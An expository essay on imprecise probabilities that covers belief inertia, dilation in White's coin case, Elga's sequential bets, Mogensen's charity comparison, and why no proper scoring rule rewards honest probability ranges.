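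This shared strength gives the forecaster opinions before she has seen any evidence. Under the prior with mean t, the probability that the first two trials will have different results is 2st(1 − t)/(s + 1). This is largest when t is 1/2, where it equals 1/4 at s = 1 and 1/3 at s = 2. She therefore has no view about whether the first trial will succeed, but she is at least 75% sure at s = 1, or 67% sure at s = 2, that the second will match the first. Someone who knew nothing about the process would have no reason to expect this.

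The choice of s also matters more over longer periods. After 100 failures, the probability of at least one success in the next 100 trials ranges from 0 to 50% at s = 1 and from 0 to 75% at s = 2. Bernard warns that a long record doesn't guarantee a narrow range for every question. After those 100 failures, even at s = 1, the probability that the chance of success is above 1 in 1,000 ranges from 0 to about 0.90. A hundred failures are unsurprising whether the chance is zero or slightly more than 1 in 1,000, so they do little to distinguish the two.

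### Why failures never raise the lower bound

With no successes, the lower probability is 0/(n + s), which is zero for any n. It comes from priors with t close to 0, which assign success a probability near zero from the start, and failures give no reason to raise it. From failures alone, the forecaster can therefore conclude that success is unlikely, but can't put a positive lower bound on its probability. The first success makes the lower probability positive. If it comes on the eleventh trial, the range at s = 1 goes from 0–0.091 to 0.083–0.167.

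A lower bound of zero is reasonable if the forecaster can't rule out that success is impossible. The model leaves out any other grounds she has for thinking it possible, such as a partial success or a related process that worked. She can include them by setting a positive minimum for t. With a minimum of 0.1 and s = 1, her lower probability after ten failures is 0.1/11, or about 0.009. But she has to justify the 0.1, and it determines her lower bound until she observes a success.

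Walley's model also requires accurate records. Priors with t close to 0 are concentrated on chances close to 0. A success shifts them away from 0 because it would be impossible if the chance were exactly 0. But if an observer has a small known probability of recording a failure as a success, or a success as a failure, a recorded success is possible even when the chance is 0. Under priors with t close enough to 0, every recorded success can then be explained as an error. The same is true of recorded failures under priors with t close enough to 1. The probability of an actual success on the next trial therefore still ranges from 0 to 1, however rare the errors are and however long the record is. Few real forecasts rest on perfect records, so this is a serious limitation of the basic model.

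### Responses to inertia

Joyce accepts inertia in cases of extreme ignorance. He argues that learning requires prior views about how data should change one's opinions, so a person without such views "cannot learn anything". Walley was not worried by it either. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he calls the vacuous set a trivial model of a trivial state, and he recommends near-vacuous sets for practical work. Rinard concludes from inertia that the vacuous set is never a legitimate state of belief.

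Joyce's answer is plausible for a strange coin, but Vallinder argues that inertia would affect almost every proposition. On Joyce's view, a credal set should contain every distribution compatible with the evidence, so before a person has any evidence, her probabilities for any contingent proposition range from 0 to 1. She could narrow her range for heads by learning the coin's objective chance or by relying on an expert. But she would first need to know that the coin is symmetrical in the ways that matter, or that the expert is reliable, and her ranges for these claims also start at 0 to 1. Vallinder concludes that her range for every proposition would stay at 0 to 1 unless her evidence logically entailed the proposition or its negation.

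This is a strong objection to letting evidence alone choose the set, since everyone thinks we know something about the next toss after seeing 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. But Vallinder agrees that it doesn't count against sets in general, because a person can start with a smaller one. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) likewise argues that inertia doesn't affect a large class of imprecise credences, and Walley's model shows that sets that avoid inertia exist. The forecaster must still choose which distributions to leave out, and she can't defend that choice just by saying that the evidence ruled them out.

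The philosopher Sarah Moss has argued that some requirements of rationality apply to a credal set as a whole instead of to each distribution in it. The Beta example fits this view well. Each prior in the set would eventually learn, but the range doesn't narrow because the set contains priors of unlimited strength. A requirement that the range narrow as evidence accumulates would exclude that set without implying that any of its members is irrational. But many sets would meet the requirement, including Walley's for every finite s, so it wouldn't determine how fast the forecaster should learn.

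Another option is to update with a threshold rule, which would drop any distribution that gave the evidence too low a probability. This would remove the stubborn priors once they had predicted badly, but Vallinder points out that the result can then depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, and a distribution gives report A a probability of 0.3, report B 0.7, and both together 0.06. If A arrives first, the distribution passes with 0.3 and then with 0.06/0.3, or 0.2. If B arrives first, it passes with 0.7 but then fails with 0.06/0.7, or about 0.09.

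The threshold rule can also leave the set empty. If a coin has a fixed chance of heads, any exact sequence of ten tosses with five heads has a probability of at most 1/1,024. With a threshold of 0.01, a forecaster who learned the whole sequence at once would have to drop every Beta prior.

A less drastic change is to weight each distribution by how well it has predicted the evidence. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range might still be 0 to 1, but nearly all the weight would be on distributions that give heads a probability near 0.5. Vallinder finds this promising, and it adds the comparison between distributions that the updating rule lacks. But it is again open to Carr's objection that such weights are just credences.

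Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, identifies another problem for those who accept inertia. A person's beliefs could depend on whether she thought of a new possibility before or after she received the evidence. A doctor who thinks of a rare disease before seeing a test result could end up with different beliefs from one who thinks of it afterwards, though both know the same things. Xu finds this hard to accept, and it does seem worse than failing to learn.

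### White's coin

Sets of probabilities can also become less definite in response to evidence. Roger White's best-known example of this uses a fair coin and a statement, S, which here can be the statement inside one of the sealed envelopes from the earlier example. The reader knows nothing about S, so her range for it is 0 to 1. A friend who knows whether S is true paints "S" on one side of the coin and "not S" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The paint hides which side is heads. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "S" facing up.

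Before the toss, the reader's credence in heads was exactly 0.5. To see what happens to it, take one distribution from her set, which gives S a probability of x. The toss doesn't depend on whether S is true, so there are four cases:

| Case | Side facing up | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| S is true, heads | "S" | x/2 |
| S is true, tails | "not S" | x/2 |
| S is false, heads | "not S" | (1 − x)/2 |
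| S is false, tails | "S" | (1 − x)/2 |

The two cases with "S" facing up have a total probability of 1/2. The coin landed heads in only one of them, which has a probability of x/2. Conditionalising gives:

p(heads | "S" faces up) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x

Each distribution now gives heads the same probability, x, that it gave S, so one that gave S 0.9 now gives heads 0.9. Her set contains every value of x, so her range for heads widens from exactly 0.5 to 0 to 1. If "not S" had faced up, each distribution would have given heads a probability of 1 − x, and the range would still have been 0 to 1. This widening is called dilation, and it happens whichever side faces up.

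White thinks this shows that something is wrong with imprecise credences. The reader knows the coin is fair, and she doesn't seem to learn how it landed from seeing a statement she knows nothing about.

Joyce and others reply that the painted side is relevant. Seeing "S" face up would prove that the coin landed heads if S were "Paris is in France", and tails if S were "Paris is in Spain". The side is irrelevant only for someone whose credence in S is exactly 0.5. The reader doesn't have that credence, so she can't tell whether the evidence favors heads or tails, or how strongly.

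The mathematics supports this reply. In 1993, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman studied when dilation occurs. For the lower end of a range to fall, the evidence must lower the probability of heads under at least one distribution. For the upper end to rise, it must raise that probability under at least one. So a range can't widen in both directions if the evidence is irrelevant under every distribution. If the reader's range for S were 0.4 to 0.7, her range for heads would become 0.4–0.7 or 0.3–0.6, both of which contain 0.5. If it were 0.6 to 0.8, the evidence would shift the probability of heads in the same direction under all her distributions, and her range for heads would become 0.6–0.8 or 0.2–0.4. Pedersen and Wheeler also reply to the charge that irrelevant evidence causes dilation.

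Another reason to accept that her credence in heads should change is that once "S" faces up, she knows that the coin landed heads if and only if S is true, so she should have the same credence in both. If her credence in heads stays at exactly 0.5, her credence in S must become exactly 0.5 too, and she will have gained a precise credence in a statement she knows nothing about by watching a coin toss. A defender of precise credences can answer that her credence in S should have been 0.5 from the beginning. But that assumes the principle of indifference, so White's coin isn't an independent argument for that principle.

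The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a reply from Hart and Titelbaum, who argue that people have poor intuitions about learning that one thing is true if and only if another is. These intuitions are a problem even with precise credences, so the puzzle may not be specific to sets of probabilities. It is unclear whether this explains every case of dilation.

A wide range can come from dilation or conflicting evidence, not only from having little evidence. The reader knows more after the toss, yet her range for heads is wider. It was narrow at first because of what she knew about fair coins, and it widened because she now links heads to something she knows nothing about.

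### The reflection principle

The reflection principle, proposed by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in 1984, is the requirement that a present credence equal the weighted average of the possible future ones. Maximum entropy violated it in Shimony and Friedman's example. If a person knows that tomorrow's evidence will rationally bring her credence to 0.7, it should be 0.7 today. White uses this principle to turn the oddity of dilation into an objection. The reader knows before the toss that her range for heads will be 0 to 1 whichever side faces up, so it seems that it should be 0 to 1 already, even though she knows the coin is fair.

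Each distribution in her set obeys the principle. The one that gives S a probability of 0.9 will give heads 0.9 if "S" faces up and 0.1 if "not S" does. The two outcomes are equally likely, so its average future probability for heads is 0.5, the same as its current one. The range for heads is the same in both cases, but the distributions most confident of heads in one case are least confident in the other. Joyce, and later Bradley and Steele, therefore reply that the reader doesn't know in advance what her future belief state will be, only the range of probabilities it will contain for heads.

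Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that this doesn't save Joyce's account, because combining it with reflection can lead to inconsistent beliefs in White's case. Supporters of imprecise credences must then give a good reason to reject reflection or accept that the rational credences in that case are precise. Rejecting reflection is easier to defend than it sounds, because the usual argument for it relies on averaging single credences, and a range of 0 to 1 isn't a number that can be averaged. Someone can keep the principle for each distribution and reject it for ranges. This defence depends on treating the range as only a summary, so it is less convincing if the reader makes decisions using just the two ends of the range.

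### The value of free evidence

The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who has a single probability distribution and maximises expected value should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. She can always ignore the evidence and choose as she would have without it. Levi and Seidenfeld then sent Good an example of dilation, where the result can fail.

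Suppose the friend offers the reader a ticket for €40 that pays €100 if the coin landed heads. She buys a ticket only if the expected gain is positive under every distribution in her set. Before she looks at the coin, the ticket is worth €50 under all of them, so she buys it for an expected gain of €10. After she looks, its expected value ranges from €0 to €100 across the set, whichever side faces up, so she refuses it. Looking at the coin therefore costs her an expected €10, so before the toss she would pay almost that much to avoid seeing it.

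Someone who used only one distribution from the set would not refuse the ticket whichever side faced up, because no distribution puts the probability of heads below 0.4 in both cases. Under the distribution that gives S a probability of 0.9, for example, the ticket is worth €90 if "S" faces up and €10 if "not S" does, so she would buy in the first case and refuse in the second, for an expected gain of €25. The loss comes from combining the set with a cautious rule, under which she buys only if the ticket is worth its price under every distribution.

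Bradley and Steele argue that part of Good's result still holds for imprecise credences. The reader can protect herself by deciding, before she looks, to buy the ticket whatever she sees. This plan has an expected gain of €10 under every distribution, while refusing in both cases gains nothing. But once she sees the coin, she would refuse the ticket under her rule, so she has to be able to keep to a plan she would no longer choose.

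## Making decisions with a set of probabilities

A forecaster with a single distribution can choose the option with the highest expected value. If she has a set of distributions, the option with the highest expected value may differ from one distribution to another, as it did for the haulage firm before the news from the two leaders. She then needs another rule for choosing, and the proposed rules often lead to different choices.

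### One decision, several rules

Suppose the firm hasn't heard the news yet, so its range for a treaty is 0.15 to 0.5. As before, it can build depots or wait, but it can also lease a small yard near the border. The yard would earn less than the depots if there is a treaty and lose less if there isn't.

| Option | Treaty | No treaty | Expected value across the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | +€60,000 | −€40,000 | −€25,000 to +€10,000 |
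| Lease | +€25,000 | −€18,000 | −€11,550 to +€3,500 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a single credence in a treaty, leasing is never the best option. Even at the break-even point of 0.4, where building and waiting are equally good, leasing has an expected loss of €800.

Maximality rules out an option only if one alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Here it rules out nothing. Leasing is better than building when the probability of a treaty is below about 0.39, and better than waiting when it is above about 0.42, so neither alternative beats it throughout the range. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, explains the idea behind the rule, which is that a person should be willing to pay something to switch to an option that is better under every distribution.

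E-admissibility permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Under this rule, the firm may build or wait, but not lease.

Under maximin expected utility, the firm chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest expected values are −€25,000 for building, −€11,550 for leasing and zero for waiting, so the firm waits. If it compared the highest expected values instead, it would build.

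The minimax expected regret rule is to choose the option whose largest expected regret, across all the distributions in the set, is smallest. An option's regret is the difference between its pay-off and the best pay-off available in the same circumstances. If there is a treaty, for example, waiting has a regret of €60,000, because building would have paid that much more.

| Option | Regret if treaty | Regret if no treaty | Largest expected regret |
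|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | €40,000 | €34,000 |
| Lease | €35,000 | €18,000 | €26,500 |
| Wait | €60,000 | 0 | €30,000 |

The firm therefore leases. It would also lease under the older minimax regret rule, which uses no probabilities and compares only the largest regret in each row.

### What each rule gets wrong

The lease shows the main weakness of maximality. Under every distribution in the set, some other option is better than leasing, but maximality permits leasing because no single option is better under all of them. E-admissibility rules out leasing, but only when all three options are available. If the firm could only lease or build, or only lease or wait, leasing would be E-admissible. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, counts this dependence on the available options against E-admissibility, because it means the rule can't be reduced to pairwise comparisons.

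The objection to maximality seems stronger, because it is odd to permit an option that no distribution in the set recommends. It is fairly natural, by contrast, for a compromise to lose its appeal when both of the options it compromises between are available. De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, gives for each rule a set of axioms that only that rule satisfies. The formal theory doesn't settle the matter, because one must still choose between the axioms.

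Interval dominance, a still more permissive rule, excludes an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. Suppose a town offers the firm €1,000 to build on one of two otherwise identical sites. The subsidised site is better under every distribution, so maximality excludes the other. The weakness of interval dominance is that it compares only the ranges of expected value. Here the ranges overlap, so it permits both sites.

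Maximin expected utility nearly always gives a definite answer, but it requires people to act as if the most pessimistic distribution for each option were correct. It can also choose an option that isn't the best under any distribution in the set. In an example from Troffaes, a coin's chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. One of several options pays 2.35 however the coin lands, and another pays 3 for heads and 2 for tails. The second's expected value can be as low as 2.28, so maximin prefers the sure 2.35. Yet under every distribution in the set, at least one of the other options has an expected value above 2.35.

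Minimax expected regret depends on the list of options in a different way. If the firm could also build twice as many depots, gaining €120,000 with a treaty and losing €80,000 without one, the largest expected regrets would be €50,000 for building, €56,500 for leasing, €60,000 for waiting and €68,000 for the double build. Adding the double build would make the firm switch from leasing to building, even though it wouldn't choose the double build. That switch is hard to defend if the firm learns nothing about the treaty from the new option. Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung describe the same effect with a delivery robot.

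### Weighted regret

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives each distribution in the set a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one weight equal to 1. Its decision rule multiplies an option's expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight, then chooses the option whose largest weighted expected regret is smallest. The rule is equivalent to minimax expected regret if every weight is 1, and to maximising expected value if the set contains only one distribution.

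When the firm learns E, it conditionalises each distribution p on E and multiplies p's weight by p(E), the probability of E under p before the update. It then divides all the new weights by the largest, so that the top weight is 1 again.

Suppose each distribution in the firm's set gives every round of talks between the two governments the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Before the treaty talks, the governments hold talks about fishing rights, which fail. Conditionalising on this failure changes none of the probabilities for a treaty, so the range stays at 0.15 to 0.5. This is another example of belief inertia, and the firm would still lease under minimax expected regret.

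The weights do change, because failure had a probability of 0.85 under the distribution with a 0.15 chance of success and 0.5 under the one with a 0.5 chance. Their weights are now 1 and 0.5/0.85, or about 0.59. The largest weighted regret from waiting, under the 0.5 distribution, falls from €30,000 to about €17,650. The largest from leasing is now €20,550, under the 0.15 distribution. Waiting has the smaller maximum, so the firm waits.

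| Fishing talks | Build | Lease | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not held | €34,000 | €26,500 | €30,000 | Lease |
| Failed | €34,000 | €20,550 | €17,650 | Wait |
| Succeeded | €20,000 | €26,500 | €30,000 | Build |

The firm would make the same three choices if its set included every fixed chance from 0 to 1, so a person can start with a completely uninformative range and still learn enough to act. Laplace's rule leads to the same decisions after the fishing talks, since it gives a treaty a probability of 1/3 after one failure and 2/3 after one success. With enough rounds, nearly all the weight falls on distributions close to the true chance, and the decision rule agrees with maximising expected value. Unlike the rule that drops distributions below a threshold, it doesn't depend on the order of the evidence.

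Halpern and Leung warn against updating the weights this way if the chance may differ from one trial to the next. If fishing rights are much easier to negotiate than border crossings, the failed talks provide little evidence about which distribution to trust on the treaty.

Carr objected that weights on distributions are just credences. Halpern and Leung accept that weights on a finite set can be rescaled into probabilities, but they don't use them to calculate an average. Listing the same distribution twice would change an equally weighted average but not a worst case, so giving every distribution a starting weight of 1 avoids one of the problems with the principle of indifference. The firm still has to decide which distributions to include, and which option it chooses can still depend on options it doesn't take.

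### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga argues that no rule of this kind can be satisfactory, so perfectly rational people must have precise credences. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who will be offered two bets on a proposition H, one straight after the other:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

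She knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about H in between. If p is her credence in H, the expected values are:

bet A: 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p

bet B: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

Bet A is worth taking if p is below 0.6, and bet B if p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so someone with a precise credence never refuses both bets.

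Suppose instead that her range for H is 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of bet A then runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality and E-admissibility both permit her to refuse bet A and then bet B. If she refuses both, she gets nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed her $5. Elga thinks a perfectly rational person would never do this, but admits he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees.

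A stricter rule could prevent it, such as betting as if her credence were the midpoint of her range, 0.45. But she would then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and if her evidence can't justify a credence of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could justify a price of exactly $45. Another fault, which Moss pointed out, is that people who follow the midpoint rule don't always bet like someone with precise credences. In Benétreau-Dupin's set of three distributions, for example, the possibilities A, B and C each have a range of 0.05 to 0.90, with a midpoint of 0.475. A person using the midpoint rule would value three €100 tickets, one on each possibility, at €47.50 each, or €142.50 in total, although exactly one of the tickets will pay.

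### Planning the whole sequence

The most obvious reply is that she should choose a plan before the first bet. She has four options: take both bets, only A, only B, or neither. Taking both is worth $5 under every distribution and taking neither is worth nothing, so maximality rules out taking neither. The other three plans are permissible because taking only A is best if p is below 0.4, taking only B is best if p is above 0.6, and taking both is best in between.

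The difficulty arises if she plans to take only bet B. Once she has refused bet A, maximality permits her either to take bet B or to refuse it. She therefore has to keep to her plan even though the rule no longer requires it, just as the reader had to buy a ticket on the painted coin after seeing which side faced up.

Elga objects with the example of Sally, who has a wide range of probabilities for rain tomorrow and cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused bet A and is then offered bet B. In another, she is offered only bet B. Her beliefs about rain are the same in both situations, and so are the consequences of taking or refusing bet B. So Elga thinks it can't be irrational to refuse bet B in one situation and rational in the other. If Sally felt guilty about breaking a plan, that would be a reason to keep it, but by assumption she doesn't mind.

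This is a good objection to the idea that plans have special authority, but it assumes that a person's past choices affect what is rational for her now only through their consequences. Someone with a precise credence can accept this assumption without difficulty, because her credence already rules out refusing both bets. Someone with a range of credences who accepts it loses the most natural way to make her separate choices consistent. This gives a defender of ranges some reason to reject the assumption, though she must still explain why a past refusal should matter.

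Another way to plan is to predict one's own later choices. Suppose the person follows maximin expected utility and knows that she will keep doing so. If she takes bet A, she will also take bet B, because the two together guarantee her $5, while bet A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B, which alone has a lowest expected value of −$7.50, and she will get nothing. She therefore compares $5 with nothing and takes bet A.

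Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich made this point against Elga, as did Jake Chandler. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that his argument doesn't work against maximin expected utility, so his claim that every rule for imprecise credences fails was too strong. But maximin expected utility sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, so someone who adopts it to avoid losing $5 on Elga's bets may lose money elsewhere. According to Mogensen, maximality permits paying in such cases but doesn't require it.

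### Letting the first choice constrain the second

Under another proposal, refusing bet A changes the person's beliefs. She drops every distribution under which refusing it was a mistake, which narrows her range for H from 0.1–0.8 to 0.6–0.8. Bet B is now worth taking under all the remaining distributions, so she takes it.

Elga replies that the agent would be changing her mind about H without any new evidence. Someone unsure about rain could reasonably wear either a waterproof poncho or a suede jacket, but on this proposal, putting on the poncho should make her more confident that it will rain. Her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather, so the objection seems decisive if the range represents what she believes.

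She could instead keep her beliefs unchanged and treat the pair of refusals as irrational, even though each refusal is permissible by itself. This avoids the problem with the poncho, but Elga also uses the example of Sally against it. Refusing bet B would complete an irrational pair if Sally had already refused bet A, but not if nobody had offered her bet A.

### Permitting both refusals

The remaining reply is that refusing both bets isn't always irrational. Isaac Levi accepted this long before Elga's paper. In his view, a person with indeterminate credences may use one distribution for the first bet and another for the second. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices.

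They add, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that Elga's reasoning would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable. The person who can't rank a career in law against one in music might swap the law firm's improved offer, with the extra €100, for a place in an orchestra, and then swap that for the law firm's original offer. Each swap was permissible because she couldn't rank the two careers, but she has lost €100 for nothing. Most people would say she should have noticed that the two swaps together would lose her €100, but few would conclude that one career must have been better than the other or that they were exactly equal.

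The comparison is persuasive, and it suggests that Elga's bets reveal a problem with sequences of choices more than with belief. But maximality still doesn't stop a person from giving up a certain $5, and someone who wants a rule that always prevents this needs either a precise credence or a further principle about sequences. Moss, Rinard and Rohan Sud have each proposed other rules, but Bradley argues that all three have trouble with a version of Ellsberg's choices. In practice, the problem is smallest when the person can consider the bets together, because maximality then rules out refusing both.

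### Mogensen's two charities

A more common complaint is that sets of probabilities leave people unable to decide. If a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, a bet that pays €1 on heads and a bet that pays €1 on tails both have an expected value somewhere between €0 and €1, and maximality can't rank them. Supporters of sets reply that this is the right result because the person has no basis for a ranking, though that is harder to accept when the decision is about saving lives than when it is about a coin.

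Mogensen considers a donor who wants only to do as much good as possible, counting everyone equally. She can give to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children in the United States at an average cost of about $7,500, or to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the nets do as much good as preventing a young child's death for every $757 to $3,197 spent. The Against Malaria Foundation seems clearly better, and the philosopher Peter Singer has used this sort of comparison to argue for giving to charities that save lives.

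Mogensen argues in four steps that the donor can't rank the two charities. The first step is that the long-run effects of a donation matter far more than its immediate ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, assuming that the value of the future is the total wellbeing in it. At that rate, a change in the risk of one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) is worth as much as one life. If a donation that saves a child also raises the risk by slightly more than that, it does more harm than good.

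The evidence about these long-run effects is thin and mixed. When fewer children die, parents tend to have fewer children, but studies disagree about whether this fully offsets the lives saved. So the nets might make the future population larger or smaller. A larger population might produce more inventions, but it might also do more damage to the environment. Either could affect the risk of extinction, and nobody knows by how much.

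Mogensen then argues that evidence this poor calls for a wide set of distributions, and that at least one distribution in the set will give Make-A-Wish the higher expected value. Under maximality, one such distribution is enough to stop the donor from preferring the Against Malaria Foundation. She doesn't prefer Make-A-Wish either, so the two are incomparable for her.

The third step is the weakest. Mogensen admits that nobody can prove the set must be this wide, since there is no accepted theory of which distributions a body of evidence permits. He relies instead on the intuition that it must be, and puts the burden of proof on those who disagree. The step is plausible if the donor has no idea how the long-run effects balance out. It would fail if she had even a weak reason to exclude every distribution that favours Make-A-Wish.

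Changing the decision rule doesn't help much. With only two options, E-admissibility gives the same answer as maximality. Maximin expected utility would probably rank the charities, but the ranking would depend on the most pessimistic estimates of their effects on the distant future, which are the least reliable numbers in the calculation. The weighted regret rule needs repeated evidence from a stable process, and nobody has observed the long-run results of similar donations. A third charity could rule out Make-A-Wish, but not the Against Malaria Foundation, by beating only Make-A-Wish under every distribution. But Mogensen expects comparisons between Make-A-Wish and GiveWell's other top charities to have the same problem.

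### Choosing on other grounds

One response is to accept the conclusion and choose for some other reason. The donor suspends judgement about which charity has the better total effects, but she may also care about other things. She might think that people have a duty to help a child in danger now, or that it is wrong to ignore serious harms already happening. She can use these reasons to choose between the options that maximality permits, instead of inventing a number for the effects on the distant future.

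This answers the charge of paralysis, because a person can act without ranking her options by their total consequences. It also leaves everyday decisions unchanged. Walking on the pavement is safer than wandering down the middle of the road under every sensible distribution, so maximality still rules out wandering down the road for anyone whose goal is to get home unhurt.

Many of the other reasons also depend on consequences. A duty to reduce suffering gives little guidance if the donor can't tell whether a donation will reduce it overall. She can limit the duty to effects she can foresee, or to people alive now, but then she needs a reason for drawing the line there. She has a fairly good reason if the duty is to the child in front of her, since most people think they owe something to particular people whatever happens in a thousand years. A project aimed at the distant future is much harder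 to justify this way, because it was chosen for its expected effects there.

### Treating the conclusion as a refutation

Others find it absurd that an impartial donor should have no preference for saving children's lives over granting wishes. They conclude that the argument has a false premise, and they reject either imprecise credences or maximality.

The case against maximality is the stronger of the two, because under this rule a single distribution can block a preference, however slightly it disagrees with the others. Suppose the expected effect of a programme ranges from one life lost to a million lives saved. Under maximality, the donor may do nothing. If a little new evidence moves the lower end to one life saved, doing nothing is no longer permissible, although the case for the programme has hardly changed. With a precise credence, a little evidence can also reverse a decision, but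 only when the expected values of the options are nearly equal, so the reversal matters much less.

A rule that allowed for degrees of preference could avoid this sudden change. For example, the donor could compare the midpoints of the two ranges of expected value and prefer one option more strongly as the gap between them grew. But this would bring back the problem with the three €100 tickets, and her choice would again depend on the exact ends of the ranges, which she probably can't state.

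The donor's case is harder to use against imprecise credences themselves. The feeling that bed nets are obviously better may come from thinking about the children they save, a part of the comparison nobody disputes. That feeling gives no independent information about population growth or the risk of extinction. If the donor has no idea how those effects balance out, her strong moral conviction about the charities doesn't show that she has, or should have, a precise credence about their balance.

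### Precise but fragile credences

The donor could also keep a precise credence while admitting that it is fragile, or not very resilient. Mogensen calls maximising expected value the "Naïve Response", because it seems to understate how uncertain the donor is. Defenders of fragile credences reply that she can still have a best guess however uncertain she is, and that this is enough to choose between two charities if she has to choose today.

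The fragility of her credence matters when she can wait. Suppose she thinks that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation will turn out either 100 units better or 100 units worse in the long run than giving to Make-A-Wish. Her credence that it will be better is 0.52, so its expected advantage is 52 − 48 = 4 units. If she could find out the truth first, she would give to the Against Malaria Foundation only if it was better and to Make-A-Wish otherwise, for an expected advantage of 0.52 × 100 = 52 units. Finding out is worth the difference of 48 units, 12 times the expected advantage of acting on her best guess. She should care much more about investigating the question than about her current credence.

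This also helps her decide which uncertainties to ignore. Almost any action changes which people meet and which children they have, with enormous effects that nobody could predict. Her credence that these effects will be good on balance is 0.5, and no research will change it, so she can ignore them. Researchers can study the effect of child survival on population growth, so she can't ignore it for the same reason.

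A donor who uses maximality has more trouble justifying research. Research also has unknown long-run effects, so some distribution in her set may favour doing something else. The precise donor avoids this problem, but only because she puts a number on those effects too. Her approach has a clear advantage if such numbers are even slightly informative, but if they aren't, choosing by her 0.52 is no better than tossing a coin, despite the calculated advantage of 4 units.

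## Scoring forecasts given as ranges, and the value of precision

Researchers can partly test whether numbers like the donor's 0.52 are informative by scoring many forecasts against their outcomes. This works well for single numbers but is much harder for ranges. The difficulty matters because forecasters paid or ranked by a score have a reason to report whatever scores best.

### The Brier score

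The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2018. The forecast scores 0.4² = 0.16 if he loses the presidency by then and 0.6² = 0.36 if he doesn't. Someone who says 50% about everything always scores 0.25.

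Suppose a forecaster has credence p in a treaty and reports q. Her expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Her report doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, so she expects to do best by reporting what she believes. If her credence is 0.3, she expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 0.3, and 0.25 for reporting 0.1 or 0.5.

This makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) defines this as a rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting her true belief. A score that used the gap itself as the penalty, instead of its square, would not be strictly proper. The same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.3 but only 0.30 for reporting 0, so she would do best by calling the treaty impossible.

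The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. It is more useful than the Brier score for rare events. A forecaster who believes 1% but reports 0.1% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.00008, though the two probabilities differ by a factor of ten. The logarithmic score separates them more clearly, but it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who reports 0% for something that then happens.

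### Why ranges are hard to score

Two simple ways to extend the Brier score to ranges fail in opposite directions. One averages the Brier scores of the range's two ends. A forecaster whose range for a treaty is 0.15 to 0.5 would then score 0.486 if there is a treaty and 0.136 if there isn't. If she reported only the midpoint, 0.325, she would score 0.456 or 0.106. The midpoint scores about 0.03 better in either case, so she has a reason to hide her imprecision.

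Her score could instead depend only on the number in her range closest to the outcome. But then "0 to 1" always gets a perfect score, so she does best by claiming to know nothing.

Singh and colleagues prove that no scoring rule solves this problem. They require a forecaster's true set to score at least as well in expectation as any other report under every distribution in the set, and strictly better under at least one. Without the "strictly better" condition, the only rules that qualify give every report the same score.

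For a yes-or-no question, a graph shows why. The horizontal axis is the probability of a treaty, and the vertical axis is the expected penalty. Each report is a straight line, because its expected penalty is the average of its penalties with and without a treaty, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

If honesty is best for someone with the vacuous set, the line for "0 to 1" is never above the line for "0.3". If honesty is also best for someone with a precise credence of 0.3, the line for "0.3" isn't above the line for "0 to 1" at 0.3, so the lines meet there. Two straight lines that meet inside the graph without crossing must be the same line, so the two reports get the same penalty whatever happens. The same argument applies to every other range, and to every other single number between 0 and 1.

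Singh and colleagues summarise similar earlier results by philosophers and statisticians. In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that a score for sets of probabilities must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let more precise forecasts beat some imprecise ones whatever the outcome. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler pointed out that such compromises can reward false precision. In 2017, Miriam Schoenfield showed that any continuous score (one that changes only slightly when the report changes slightly) either is trivial or fails to calibrate in natural decision problems.

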